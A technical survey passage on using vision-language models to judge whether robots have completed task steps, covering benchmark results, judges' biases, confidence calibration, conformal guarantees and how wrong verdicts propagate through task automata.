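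Navasardyan and colleagues think the same difference runs through the rest of the benchmark. In the errors they looked at, the detectors mostly noticed when the robot had handled the wrong object or one of the wrong colour, but mostly missed grippers that closed on nothing, grasps that slipped, and objects released slightly out of place. Neither the type of robot nor the type of task seemed to predict the errors. The researchers looked through a small share of the wrong answers without a fixed protocol, and they describe these findings as an impression, not a measurement. The assembly scores are measurements, but assembly is also unusual in other ways, because the parts are small and judging them may require knowledge of the board.

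Still, the explanation is plausible, and it fits Gemma's results in the simulated scene fairly well. A proposition such as "the red cube is in the tray" is a much safer choice for an automaton than "the plug is fully inserted". A force sensor may detect full insertion better than any camera. Four of the *FailBench* sources recorded force or sound, but the detectors received only images and text.

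### Training a model specifically for the job

Every specialist in *FailBench* scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Because the models differed in size as well as training, Navasardyan and colleagues also compared each specialist with the model it was built from, using the same prompt and settings. All five specialists scored lower than the original models. The difference was negligible for Guardian (0.627 against 0.629) and substantial for ViFailback-8B (0.587 against 0.675). Guardian came that close only because its developers had also built two of the sources. On the other eleven, it scored 0.596 and the original model scored 0.639.

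A published accuracy score can mislead when most of the test attempts are failures. RoboFAC-7B's developers reported an accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored about the same. On a balanced sample of 60 attempts from the same collection, the model labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

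In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about special training. Their benchmark has 2,831 recorded episodes from 14 types of robot. A model scores each episode from 1 (no progress) to 5 (fully done), and its error is the average distance from the correct score. They trained RoboReward-8B for this task, starting from Qwen3-VL-8B, and it came first of 22 models with an average error of 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.89 for the original Qwen3-VL-8B.

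Lee and colleagues kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks, but both came from the same collections, and they made the unsuccessful examples in the same ways, by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with an instruction that the robot had not carried out. The similarity between the training and test data is therefore part of the explanation, and the measure is probably another part. *FailBench* includes 100 clips from this benchmark and counts a score of 5 as success and a 2 or 3 as failure. On those clips, RoboReward-8B and the original Qwen model both had a balanced accuracy of 0.71. If the correct score is 2, a model that improves its guess from 4 to 3 has halved its error, but its yes-or-no verdict is the same, so an automaton with ordinary arrows would gain nothing.

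The two benchmarks also rank general-purpose models differently. Gemini 3 Flash, the best detector in *FailBench*, came twelfth in Lee and colleagues' ranking. GPT-5 mini may have come second there partly because Lee and colleagues also used it to plan the altered instructions and to check the labels before a person reviewed them. On the episodes that human evaluators had originally scored, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen model.

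In both studies, the judges' error varied widely between collections of recordings. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 points on one laboratory's recordings and 1.37 on another's. A score from one setting, such as *RoboJev*'s on a single type of arm, is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge will do in a different kitchen or with a different camera.

### Which way the errors lean

Published studies disagree about whether judges typically lean towards "done" or "not done", and the two biases cause different problems. Navasardyan and colleagues report a bias towards success. In the reasoning Gemma writes before it answers, they found that it often identified the doubtful point but settled on success anyway. In one case, a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma's reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but never resolved it. In another, the robot had dropped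 an apple on the way to a bowl, and Gemma described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Given three camera views of some grapes, it relied on the one in which they seemed to be in the gripper, although the other two showed them on the table.

These examples come from one model and from the same informal reading as the observations about contact. There is also a small direct measurement from one source, which consists of 30 staged kitchen failures. Gemini 3 Flash judged 18 of them successful, and Gemma judged 8 successful. In a second run with different settings, the counts were 13 for Gemini and 11 for Gemma, so the exact numbers are unstable.

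Wu and Gao (2026), in *OSCAR*, found a judge that erred in the opposite direction. They built a model that generates video of what a robot's actions would lead to, and they needed a judge for the generated attempts. To test GPT-5 in that role, they had it judge 100 real recordings that humans had already labeled, half of them as successes. It agreed with the label on 78. It missed 17 of the 50 successes but passed only five of the 50 failures.

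The difference may come partly from the models, GPT-5 and Gemma, but the prompt may matter more. Wu and Gao told GPT-5 to report success only if the task was "fully completed as described", which makes it more likely to call borderline attempts failures. They did not test a looser wording, so their results don't show how much the wording contributed to GPT-5's lean towards failure. The human labels matter too, because a strict judge will appear to miss successes if raters give credit for mostly complete attempts. Training data can also bias a judge, as with RoboFAC-7B, which called 58 of 60 attempts failures.

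A model's bias can also vary from question to question. In the simulated scene, Gemma answered yes far too often for the drawer but about as often as it should for the window, where its wrong yes and wrong no answers nearly cancelled out. Lee and colleagues give similar examples for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robot work. For the instruction "Pull the drawer out", it gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer shut and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. It also gave full marks for placing a toy monkey on a towel when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel.

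Lee and colleagues then had the same model describe the three videos. It got the objects and the layout right each time, but it described a firm grasp and a pull in the first video that had not happened, and its account of the second stopped before the drawer opened. It seems to have filled in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence, or failed to follow the events towards the end. Errors like these can make a judge too generous or too strict, so a designer can't assume that vision-language models in general lean one way. The designer has to measure which way the model errs on the particular question, with the prompt that the system will use.

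### Longer reasoning, votes and cropped images

In *FailBench*, Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464. Navasardyan and colleagues take this to mean that too little reasoning is not the cause of the errors. That seems fair, but the comparison does not show that letting the model think for longer would be useless. Hard cases presumably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. A proper test would give the same model the same attempts with different reasoning budgets.

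A majority vote among the three strongest detectors scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. On the assembly recordings the vote scored 0.55, lower than Gemini alone. The gain was small even though the detectors' mistakes overlap little. For an average pair of detectors, both were wrong on only 28% of the attempts that at least one got wrong, and all three of the strongest failed together on just 134 of the 2,197 attempts. But a majority vote is right only when at least two of the three are, and on many attempts just one was.

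Cropping the image worked somewhat better. A model receives the instruction and four frames from the attempt, but not the outcome, and draws one rectangle around the area that will show whether the attempt succeeded. The program then crops images from fixed cameras to that rectangle, leaves images from moving cameras uncropped, and passes them all to the judge with the usual prompt. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points, from 0.773 to 0.797.

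Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 63. It helped most where the workspace was wide and the important object small, including a gain of almost 11 points on one simulated source. On two other sources, the score fell by 4 points or more. Gemma also improved, from 0.768 to 0.787, when Gemini drew the crop rectangles, but by less than a point when Gemma drew its own.

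Further tests suggest that cropping works by removing distractions. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle helped almost as much as cutting it away, and enlarging the cropped picture to the original size helped less than leaving it small. The hard cases remained difficult. On assembly, Gemini went from 0.57 to 0.59, and the best result from any combination was 0.65, by Gemma with a blacked-out background.

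### Judging steps instead of final outcomes

*FailBench* evaluates judgments of whole attempts, whereas a task automaton requires a judgment of each step. At the end of an attempt, the robot has usually stopped and the result is in view. Partway through, the gripper may be covering the object, and the judge has to distinguish a finished step from a nearly finished one.

In *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal*, ElMallah, Chhajer and Lee (2025) argue that robotics researchers should routinely report the outcome of every step. They cite a robot that succeeded at a pancake task only 17% of the time. It picked up the spatulas and flipped the pancake on every attempt, and failed only when putting the pancake on the plate, which a single success rate would not show. They propose having a vision-language model score each subgoal as 0 or 1 from the recording.

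They define two ways to measure such a judge. Suppose there are $N$ recordings of a task with $n$ subgoals, and let $y_{j,k}$ be 1 if the robot really completed subgoal $k$ in recording $j$, and $\hat{y}_{j,k}$ the judge's verdict. The accuracy for one subgoal is the share of recordings in which the verdict on it is right:

$$A_k = \frac{\left|\{\, j : y_{j,k} = \hat{y}_{j,k} \,\}\right|}{N}$$

and the accuracy for the whole task counts a recording only if every verdict in it is right:

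$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\left|\{\, j : y_{j,k} = \hat{y}_{j,k} \text{ for every } k \,\}\right|}{N}$$

The share of recordings in which a judge gets every step right can be much lower than its accuracy on a single step. A judge that is right about each of five steps 90% of the time would get all five right in 59% of recordings if its errors were independent. The same calculation for Gemma's five labels in the simulated scene gives all five right in about 42% of frames. ElMallah and colleagues point out that errors are often linked, since a missed grasp can affect the verdicts on every later step. Their paper describes a design for an evaluation tool and doesn't measure a judge's accuracy.

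The best source of single-step measurements is the question set in *MotorMind*. Li and colleagues wrote 80 questions on whether a subgoal is complete and 80 on progress, which ask whether a recent change in the scene has brought the robot closer to its subgoal. They tested six models.

| Model | Subgoal complete? | Progress made? | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.5% | 76.25% | 8.7 s |
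| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 65.0% | 55.0% | 0.28 s |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 62.5% | 50.0% | 3.0 s |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 58.75% | 52.5% | 0.40 s |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | 50.0% | 43.75% | 0.59 s |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | 47.5% | 50.0% | 0.40 s |

These are plain accuracies, so they aren't directly comparable with the balanced scores from *FailBench*. The two Hy-Embodied models did poorly in both tests, which is further evidence that general training on robot data does not produce a good judge. GPT-6 Astra is clearly ahead of the others, but the sample is small, and 66 right answers out of 80 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 73% to 89%. It also takes nearly nine seconds to answer, about 30 times as long as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model Li and colleagues chose for their robot. That is fast enough to check a step once it ends, but too slow to monitor the gripper while it moves.

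Every model except the weakest did better on completion than on progress. This suggests caution about systems that reward an agent for small advances between steps, but it doesn't prove that progress is harder to judge, because the two sets have different answer options.

The robot's own sensors can do some of this judging. *LADDER* (2026), a simulated benchmark of long tasks, includes one verifier that uses proprioception (the robot's measurements of its own body) and one with privileged access to the simulation. On one group of tasks with ten subgoals, the robot's basic policy scored 12.5 out of 100 alone, 39.7 with the proprioceptive verifier and 43.8 with the privileged one. Scores with the two verifiers were also within about four points of each other at most other task lengths. In that setting, even a perfect judge would have improved little on the proprioceptive verifier, and most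 of the remaining failures must have had other causes.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

The leading proprietary model in *FailBench*, Gemini 3 Flash, dates from 2025, and the benchmark includes none of the largest models of 2026. The most direct evidence that newer models make better judges is GPT-6 Astra's lead in *MotorMind*, though the model still gave a wrong answer to 14 of 80 questions about whether a step was finished.

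More general vision tests suggest that models still have visual weaknesses despite their progress in reasoning and coding. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) has 85 questions that people find easy, such as counting the separate regions or connected shapes in a picture. The questions require scanning a whole image systematically or following a path through it, and there is no partial credit. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. Of six leading models, GPT-5.5 scored highest with nine correct answers (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

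*HumanSightBench* (November 2026) covers a wider range of skills, from reading text to tracking objects, in 2,876 short questions. It also found consistent weaknesses in current models on tasks that people do effortlessly.

Neither test includes questions about whether a robot has finished a step, and most of their questions resemble a judge's work less than *FailBench* does. Deciding whether a cube is in a drawer does not require counting regions, so models that failed nearly all of the July exam might still do this well. The tests are more relevant to propositions that depend on following an object through a sequence of images or comparing small details across a scene. For those, a model's strength in mathematics or programming is a poor guide to how reliable its verdicts will be.

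## Confidence, thresholds and conditional guarantees

A judge that is wrong on a quarter of attempts can still be useful if its confidence is low on those attempts, because the robot can then look again before it moves on. The judge therefore has to return a confidence score with each verdict, and the designer needs a rule for deciding from that score whether the robot should advance.

The rule is simple if the number is a reliable probability. Let $p$ be the probability that the cube is in the drawer, $c_e$ the cost of advancing too early and $c_l$ the cost of advancing too late. Advancing is the better choice when $(1-p)\,c_e < p\,c_l$, which means when

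$$p > \frac{c_e}{c_e + c_l}$$

If shutting an empty drawer is nine times as bad as a short delay, the threshold is 0.9. A designer who leaves it at 0.5 in effect treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

### Where the number comes from

The cheapest source is the probability of the yes token. A model assigns a raw score, called a logit, to every token it could write next. If $z_{yes}$ and $z_{no}$ are the logits of the two answers, the confidence is

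$$p = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

Another method is repeated sampling, in which the designer asks the model the same question ten times with some randomness and counts the yes answers. This takes ten times as much computation, and it measures only consistency, so a judge that misreads the picture in the same way every time gets the highest score. The designer can also ask the model to write down its confidence as a number, such as 80%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that combines approaches. The model starts to write "0.", and a program averages the possible next digits, weighted by their probabilities. Each digit counts as the middle of its range, so 7 counts as 0.75 and 9 as 0.95. If the model gives those two digits equal chances, the confidence is 0.85.

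Studies of language models differ on which method of estimating confidence is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists some that favour stated confidence, some that favour token probabilities and some that favour agreement between samples. It shows that the best method can change with how the methods are compared, even when the answers are identical. For models that take images, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Instinct vs. Reflection* that token probabilities and stated confidence often disagree on multiple-choice questions, and that combining the two gave better estimates.

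*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports a further weakness in vision-language models' stated confidence, which changed little when the researchers replaced or deleted the reasoning behind an answer and was linked most weakly to visual evidence. This confidence may reflect how often the model is right in general, but an automaton needs a signal that identifies doubtful frames. Token probabilities therefore look like the better starting point for a judge, although these studies did not test the methods on judging whether a robot had completed a step.

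None of these methods deals well with questions that can't be answered from the image. A model asked whether an unseen cabinet is open ought to return about 0.5, but most of its training questions had the answer in the picture. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) therefore offers the model a third answer, "null". If null is the most probable token, the system sets the confidence to 0.5 and leaves its earlier estimate unchanged. This suits questions about hidden objects, such as a cube inside a closed drawer.

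### Measuring and correcting calibration

To check calibration, a designer sorts labelled examples into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of examples in which the proposition was true. A plot of one against the other is a reliability curve, and a perfectly calibrated judge lies on the diagonal. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of examples $n_b$ in each bin:

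$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share true}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

Suppose a judge returns 0.9 for 100 images, 70 of which show a completed subgoal, and 0.2 for another 100, 20 of which do. The gaps between confidence and completion rate are 0.2 and 0, which average to an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.1. A low ECE does not make a judge useful. If 40% of attempts succeed, a judge that returns 0.4 for every image has an ECE of zero but doesn't distinguish successes from failures.

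The standard correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant $T$ fitted on labelled data. If the yes token's logit is 2 higher than the no token's, the confidence is 0.88 without scaling and 0.73 with $T = 2$. A $T$ below 1 makes the judge more confident. Scaling never changes the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same. It also never changes which answer is more probable, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. Platt scaling adds an offset, which can move examples across the threshold. A designer who needs only verdicts can skip both methods and fit the threshold by trying different values on labelled images.

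### RoboJev on familiar and unfamiliar robots

*RoboJev* (Chen, October 2026) calibrates its probabilities by adding a small offset to the logits of its two answer tokens, "true" and "false", and dividing by $T = 0.9$. The offsets are about 0.0001, so this correction changes the probabilities slightly and almost never changes a verdict at the threshold of 0.5.

Chen fine-tuned the judge on 52,598 recorded episodes and compared it with the model it started from, using identical images and instructions.

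| Test set | Judge | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of robot, 268 episodes | RoboJev | 95.2% | 0.993 |
| Same type of robot, 268 episodes | Starting model | 88.1% | 0.979 |
| Unseen labs and robots, 459 episodes | RoboJev | 78.2% | 0.890 |
| Unseen labs and robots, 459 episodes | Starting model | 79.4% | 0.900 |

Fine-tuning helped considerably on the familiar robot but not elsewhere. The small deficit on the unseen labs is within the margin of error. Those labs' recordings also seem to be harder in general. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which saw only four frames per attempt, scored 77.8% and 79.1% on them, compared with about 93% on the familiar robot.

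RoboJev's ECE rose from 0.032 on the familiar robot to 0.148 on the unseen labs, where it often gave probabilities lower than the true success rate. In an automaton, these low probabilities would cause missed completions. Lowering the threshold might recover some of them, although no threshold can reverse the fall in AUROC. Chen recommends choosing the threshold on labelled recordings from the new setting.

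Some videos do not show clearly whether the robot succeeded. A person who labelled 200 public recordings for Chen's test could not tell for 65 of them. Chen also scored only whole episodes, and warns that a system using the judge for live control would need its own threshold and further tests.

### What a yes is worth when completions are rare

About 41% of the 268 episodes in RoboJev's main test were successes. When an automaton queries its judge on every frame, the proportion of frames in which a step is newly complete may be far smaller.

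Precision drops sharply when the proposition is rarely true, as in the earlier cube example. If a judge has a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.02, and the proposition holds in 100 of 10,000 frames, the judge gives 95 correct yes verdicts and 198 wrong ones. Only about 32% of its yes verdicts are right, compared with 98% on a test set with equal numbers of true and false cases. Confidence scores calibrated on balanced data, or on the final frames of episodes, are therefore far too high when the judge runs on every frame.

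A common remedy is to advance only after two consecutive yes verdicts. If the errors on the two frames are independent, the false positive rate falls to $0.02^2 = 0.0004$ and the true positive rate to $0.95^2 = 0.9025$. This gives about four false alarms and 90 correct detections, so 96% of the double yes verdicts are right. However, the judge now misses nearly 10% of completions at the first opportunity, up from 5%.

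If the errors are identical, the second frame adds nothing and the figure stays at 32%. Real errors fall in between, and those in neighbouring frames from a fixed camera are probably closer to identical. If half of the false yes verdicts persist into the next frame, 99 false alarms remain and slightly under half of the double yes verdicts are right. A designer can measure this persistence on labelled video by counting how often one false yes follows another. Requiring two yes verdicts doesn't work for an event that lasts a single step, such as a pickup, because only one frame shows it.

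### One threshold for every proposition

The calibration data matters just as much when the verdicts feed into a formal check. *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (Sharan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) introduces NeuS-V, which scores how well a generated video follows its prompt. A language model turns the prompt into propositions and a temporal formula, such as "if the cyclist signals, the cyclist eventually turns". A vision-language model then answers yes or no for each proposition over three frames at a time, and NeuS-V uses the answer's token probability as the confidence score.

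These scores become the transition probabilities of an automaton that represents the video. If "cyclist turns" has a score of 0.8 and "cyclist avoids obstacle" a score of 0.9, the state in which both hold gets a probability of 0.72, provided the other propositions are certain. Multiplying the scores treats the errors on different propositions as independent. A model checker, a program that examines every path through an automaton, then calculates the probability that the video satisfies the formula.

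Before this step, Sharan and colleagues adjust each proposition's score with a threshold that they fit only once per vision-language model. They used 40,000 pairs of photographs and captions, made the false examples by giving photographs the wrong captions, and chose the threshold with the highest accuracy. A random caption usually describes a different scene, so these false examples are much easier to judge than a nearly shut drawer. One threshold also can't suit propositions as different as those about the cube and the window in *RM-VLM*. Parac and Ardon avoid both problems by measuring error rates separately for each proposition.

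The choice of judge had a large effect on NeuS-V's final scores. When the judge received one frame at a time, the scores' correlation with human ratings for four video generators ranged from 0.29 to 0.51 with InternVL2-8B as the judge, and from −0.02 to 0.16 with Llama 3.2. The formulas and the model checker were the same. Sharan and colleagues attributed the difference to Llama's overconfidence, which their calibration had not removed.

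### What a proof about the automaton covers

A model checker can prove, for example, that the drawer automaton never reaches its accepting stage unless it has earlier received a label containing *open*. The proof holds for every possible sequence of labels, but it applies to the drawer itself only as far as the labels are correct. The judge could mistake a shadow for a gap and output *open* while the drawer stays shut.

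A simple bound connects the two. Suppose the judge gives $n$ verdicts, and each is wrong with probability at most $e$. Let $E_i$ be the event that verdict $i$ is wrong. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. So

$$P(\text{at least one wrong verdict}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(E_i) \le ne$$

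and the whole label sequence is correct with probability at least $1 - ne$. This is called the union bound, and it needs no assumption about whether the errors are independent.

The bound weakens quickly as verdicts accumulate. With an error rate of one in four, roughly that of the best detector in *FailBench*, it guarantees nothing after four verdicts. Three questions on each of 200 frames make 600 verdicts, and a 95% guarantee for all of them requires an error rate below 1 in 12,000. Even Gemma's labels on GeoGrid were wrong about 1 time in 250. The bound is also pessimistic, because many wrong verdicts do no harm. For example, a false yes to "is the cube in the drawer?" changes nothing while the automaton is still waiting for the drawer to open.

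Yang, Neary and Topcu (2023), in *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, reduce risky verdicts by letting the controller wait. They treat a detection as true if the object detector's score is above 0.45 and false if it is below 0.2. Scores in between are "uncertain" and keep the automaton at its current stage. In their road-crossing example, the detector mistook a red light for a green one, but the controller did not cross because the score of 0.4 was in the uncertain range.

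At these thresholds, 98.3% of the "true" verdicts and 97.5% of the "false" verdicts on a set of driving images were correct. A model checker proved that the controller never crosses on red if every definite verdict is correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that a run with $N$ definite verdicts is safe with probability at least $0.975^N$, which is 88% for the five verdicts in the example and would be 8% for a hundred. Multiplying requires each verdict to be at least 97.5% likely to be correct given that the earlier ones were correct. The union bound does not require this and gives a lower bound of 87.5% for five verdicts.

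The calculation also assumes that the validation images come from the same distribution as the task images. Yang and colleagues state this assumption, but then use the same thresholds and the same 97.5% for a robot arm sorting coloured blocks. The figure is hard to justify for that task because the scene looks nothing like a street.

This dependence on the setting is unavoidable. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) define a network's error rate as a sum over all possible inputs, each weighted by how likely the system is to meet it in operation. They doubt that a perfect model exists for any real-world application, and argue for statistical guarantees instead. The $e$ in the union bound is an error rate of this kind, so it changes with the kitchen, the camera and the robot's behaviour.

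Azran and colleagues use a similar sum to plan under uncertainty. Their system lists the most probable states of the world until their total probability reaches a chosen level $\theta$, then looks for a plan that works in all of them. If the differences between each proposition's estimated probability and its truth value add up to less than $\theta$, the list must contain the true state. This is because the true state then has a probability above $1 - \theta$, so the list can't reach $\theta$ without it.

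In a simulated household with GPT-4.1 as the judge, Azran and colleagues' system completed 86.7% of simple tasks, 57.1% of medium tasks and 66.7% of hard tasks. A planner that treated every verdict as fact completed 40.0%, 21.4% and 0%. On the medium and hard tasks, the two systems' first plans were valid equally often, so the advantage there must have come during execution. Azran and colleagues' system also has more cautious rules for when to replan during execution.

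### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a judge's scores into answers with a chosen error rate, even if the scores are badly calibrated. The designer collects labelled images that the judge was not trained on. For each one, a program computes how badly the judge did, as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer. With 99 images and a target of 90%, the program sorts these scores and takes the 90th smallest as a cutoff, $q$. For a new image, it keeps every answer whose own score is at most $q$:

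$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - p(y \mid x) \le q \,\}$$

If $q$ is 0.7, the program keeps any answer with a probability of at least 0.3. An image with a yes probability of 0.8 gets the single answer yes, and one with 0.6 gets both yes and no, which an automaton can treat as "uncertain". The set of kept answers contains the correct one at least 90% of the time, because the new image's score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks and so has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

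The 90% target is an average over all frames, which is a problem when completions are rare. If a step is complete in 1% of frames, a judge that always answers no is right 99% of the time and meets the target without ever detecting a completion. One solution is to calibrate separately on the completed frames.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to propositions judged from camera images. An image encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a proposition such as "the object is not grasped" counts as true if the current image's list is close enough to that of at least one of several reference images. In the paper's example, the threshold is a distance of 0.409. The distance rises from 0.327 at first to 0.427 in the fourth frame, when the gripper grasps the object and the proposition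 becomes false.

Conformal prediction chooses that threshold using one score per recording. The guarantee limits how often the monitor misses a true proposition, but it does not limit false alarms. If a transition fires when a proposition becomes true, the automaton will therefore rarely miss a completion but may still advance too early. The judge in the base-rate example would satisfy a 95% guarantee of this kind, even though two thirds of its yes verdicts are wrong.

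*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) works backward from the model's top answer for an object in the image to the error rate at which that answer would be the only one left. The recognized objects then determine which propositions hold at the start of a plan, and a model checker tests the plan against a set of rules. If the system is too uncertain about what it sees, the robot looks again. The usual proof requires the designer to fix the error rate in advance, so a rate that depends on the image is better treated as an estimate than as a guarantee.

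### When the agent's behaviour changes the images

The argument about ranks assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration images and the new image are like draws from one shuffled pile. A new camera or a new policy breaks this assumption. Suppose a designer calibrates the judge on recordings in which the arm either drops the cube cleanly into the drawer or misses widely. A later policy often leaves the cube balanced on the drawer's edge. The calibration set contains no such images, so the designer can't use its cutoff to predict how often the judge will get them wrong. Training a policy against the judge can make the shift worse, because training favours behaviour that the judge scores highly.

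*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) points out that every policy update violates exchangeability, and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) treats a threshold as valid only for the policy that produced its calibration data. Both add a safety margin to cover the next policy. To choose that margin, a designer must bound how much the policy change can alter the scores. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that methods that adjust for such a shift need to know how the old and new distributions are related, which is hard to determine in high-dimensional spaces. Camera images are high-dimensional, so this difficulty applies to them.

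A shift in the images weakens the guarantee by at most the total variation distance between the calibration images and the new ones, which is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to any event. At a distance of 0.1, a 90% guarantee becomes an 80% one, and at 0.9 it falls to 0%. *C-GRPO* (2026) gives a bound of this type for language models in training. A model calibrated on school mathematics stayed well above the bound even on much harder science questions, so the worst case may be rare in practice. Recalibrating at each training checkpoint reduced the problem further. For a visual judge, though, each recalibration needs correct labels for the new images, and outside a simulator a person has to provide them.

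## How a wrong verdict carries over to later steps

When a judge scores finished attempts, as in *FailBench*, a wrong verdict affects only that attempt's score. Inside an automaton, the verdict also determines which stage the automaton is in, and the stage determines what the robot does next and what later verdicts mean. One wrong verdict can therefore keep affecting the task long after the judge's verdicts are correct again.

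### The chance of a false advance

Suppose the drawer automaton is in $u_1$. The drawer is open and the gripper is carrying the cube towards it for 100 frames. On each frame the judge answers "is the cube in the drawer?", and the right answer is always no. With a false positive rate $f$ of 0.5% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false yes in $n$ frames is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n = 1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$$

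With hard tracking, which treats every verdict as true, a judge that is wrong once in 200 frames would make the robot start closing an empty drawer in about 40% of 100-frame runs and 92% of 500-frame runs. That error rate would be excellent by the standards of the earlier tests. Limiting this mistake to 5% of 100-frame runs requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 2,000.

If a judge has a 0.5% error rate per frame and its errors are not independent, the probability of at least one error in 100 frames could be anywhere from 0.5%, when the judge is wrong on all the frames or on none, to the union bound of 50%.

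A later query can correct a missed completion. Once the cube is in the drawer, a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and independent errors will miss it three times in a row in only 1 in 1,000 cases. Querying the judge more often therefore shortens the delay caused by missed completions, but it also creates more chances for a premature transition.

### What each error costs

Suppose the false yes comes at frame 60. The automaton enters $u_2$, and the robot pushes the drawer shut with the cube still in its gripper. Even if every later verdict is correct, the run fails, because the last arrow requires *in and not open*, *in* is false, and no arrow leads from $u_2$ back to $u_1$. The robot stands at the shut drawer until time runs out. A designer can add an arrow back to $u_1$ on *not in*, but then a single false no sends the robot to place a cube that is already in the drawer.

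*Robo-MLT* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a monitor switches steps too early or too late. Its two-armed robot runs blood samples through an analyser. The robot grasps a tube, removes and discards the cap, docks with the analyser, inserts the tube, withdraws it and throws it away. Inserting and withdrawing look almost the same on camera, so the system tracks the robot's progress using a plan with a pointer to the current step. The researchers replayed 50 recorded workflows, containing 335 step boundaries, to a general-purpose model (Qwen3.7-Max, with no extra training) and to small monitors trained on demonstrations.

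| Monitor | On time | Early | Late | Missed | Workflows with every switch on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 96 | 220 | 14 | 5 | 10 of 50 |
| Trained, 1 frame | 172 | 148 | 12 | 3 | 18 |
| Trained, 2 frames | 317 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 34 |
| Trained, 4 frames | 321 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 39 |
| Trained, 6 frames | 333 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 48 |
| Trained, 8 frames | 309 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 32 |

The general-purpose model advanced too early at about two thirds of the boundaries. A single frame from just before the end of a step looks much like one from just after it, so short windows lead to early switches. With a long window, most of the frames still show the previous movement when the step ends, so the switch comes late. Zeng and colleagues also require two consecutive readings above the threshold before advancing, which adds a little delay.

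The two-frame monitor was on time at 95% of boundaries but got only 34 of the 50 workflows entirely right, about what independent errors would produce with six or seven boundaries per workflow. Qwen3.7-Max was on time at 29% of boundaries. If its errors had been independent, it should have got practically no workflows entirely right, but it got ten. Its errors must have clustered, either because some recordings were much harder than others or because one early switch led to wrong verdicts at later steps.

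With the six-frame monitor, the real robot completed 82% of blood-gas trials and 70% of tube-sorting trials. It completed 52% and 56% with the one-frame monitor, and 38% and 44% with Qwen3.7-Max, though Qwen3.7-Max also slowed the robot because every decision went through a remote interface. In some of the one-frame monitor's failures, the robot tried to remove the cap from a tube it had not yet grasped. Zeng and colleagues report that late switches mostly caused delays. When a person advanced the plan by hand, the robot completed 80% and 74%, so better timing could hardly have improved on the six-frame monitor's results.

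A missed completion can do more damage when repeating a step changes the world. *RMBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces simulated tasks that depend on memory and a policy in which a small classifier decides when each subtask has ended. In one task, the robot presses buttons a set number of times. If the classifier misses a press, the robot presses again and the count is wrong. In another, the classifier did not detect that the button press was over, and one arm began moving blocks while the other stayed at the button. When the researchers replaced the classifier with exact signals from the simulator, average success on the four hardest tasks rose from 28.5% to 45.3%. They concluded that mistimed transitions limited this policy more than the design of its memory did.

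That classifier advances after eight positive readings since the subtask began, consecutive or not. One false positive is therefore not enough to advance, but false positives can add up over a long subtask. A rule that requires consecutive positive readings resets its count to zero after each negative one.

### False alarms on forbidden events

A false yes usually does the most damage when it concerns an event that the task forbids, because reaching the rejecting stage ends the episode. If the gripper hides the cube and the judge returns yes for *lost*, the automaton stops a run that was going well, and no later verdict can restart it.

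The judge also has the most chances to get such propositions wrong, because a false yes to *lost* matters at every unfinished stage, while a false yes to *in* matters only when the automaton is waiting for the cube. If the false positive rate is 0.5% per frame and errors are independent, a false yes ends 78% of good 300-frame runs. In a GeoGrid task where the agent must avoid all triangles, Parac, Ardon and colleagues found that randomly flipping 2% of the labels cut a hard-tracking agent's success to 0.70.

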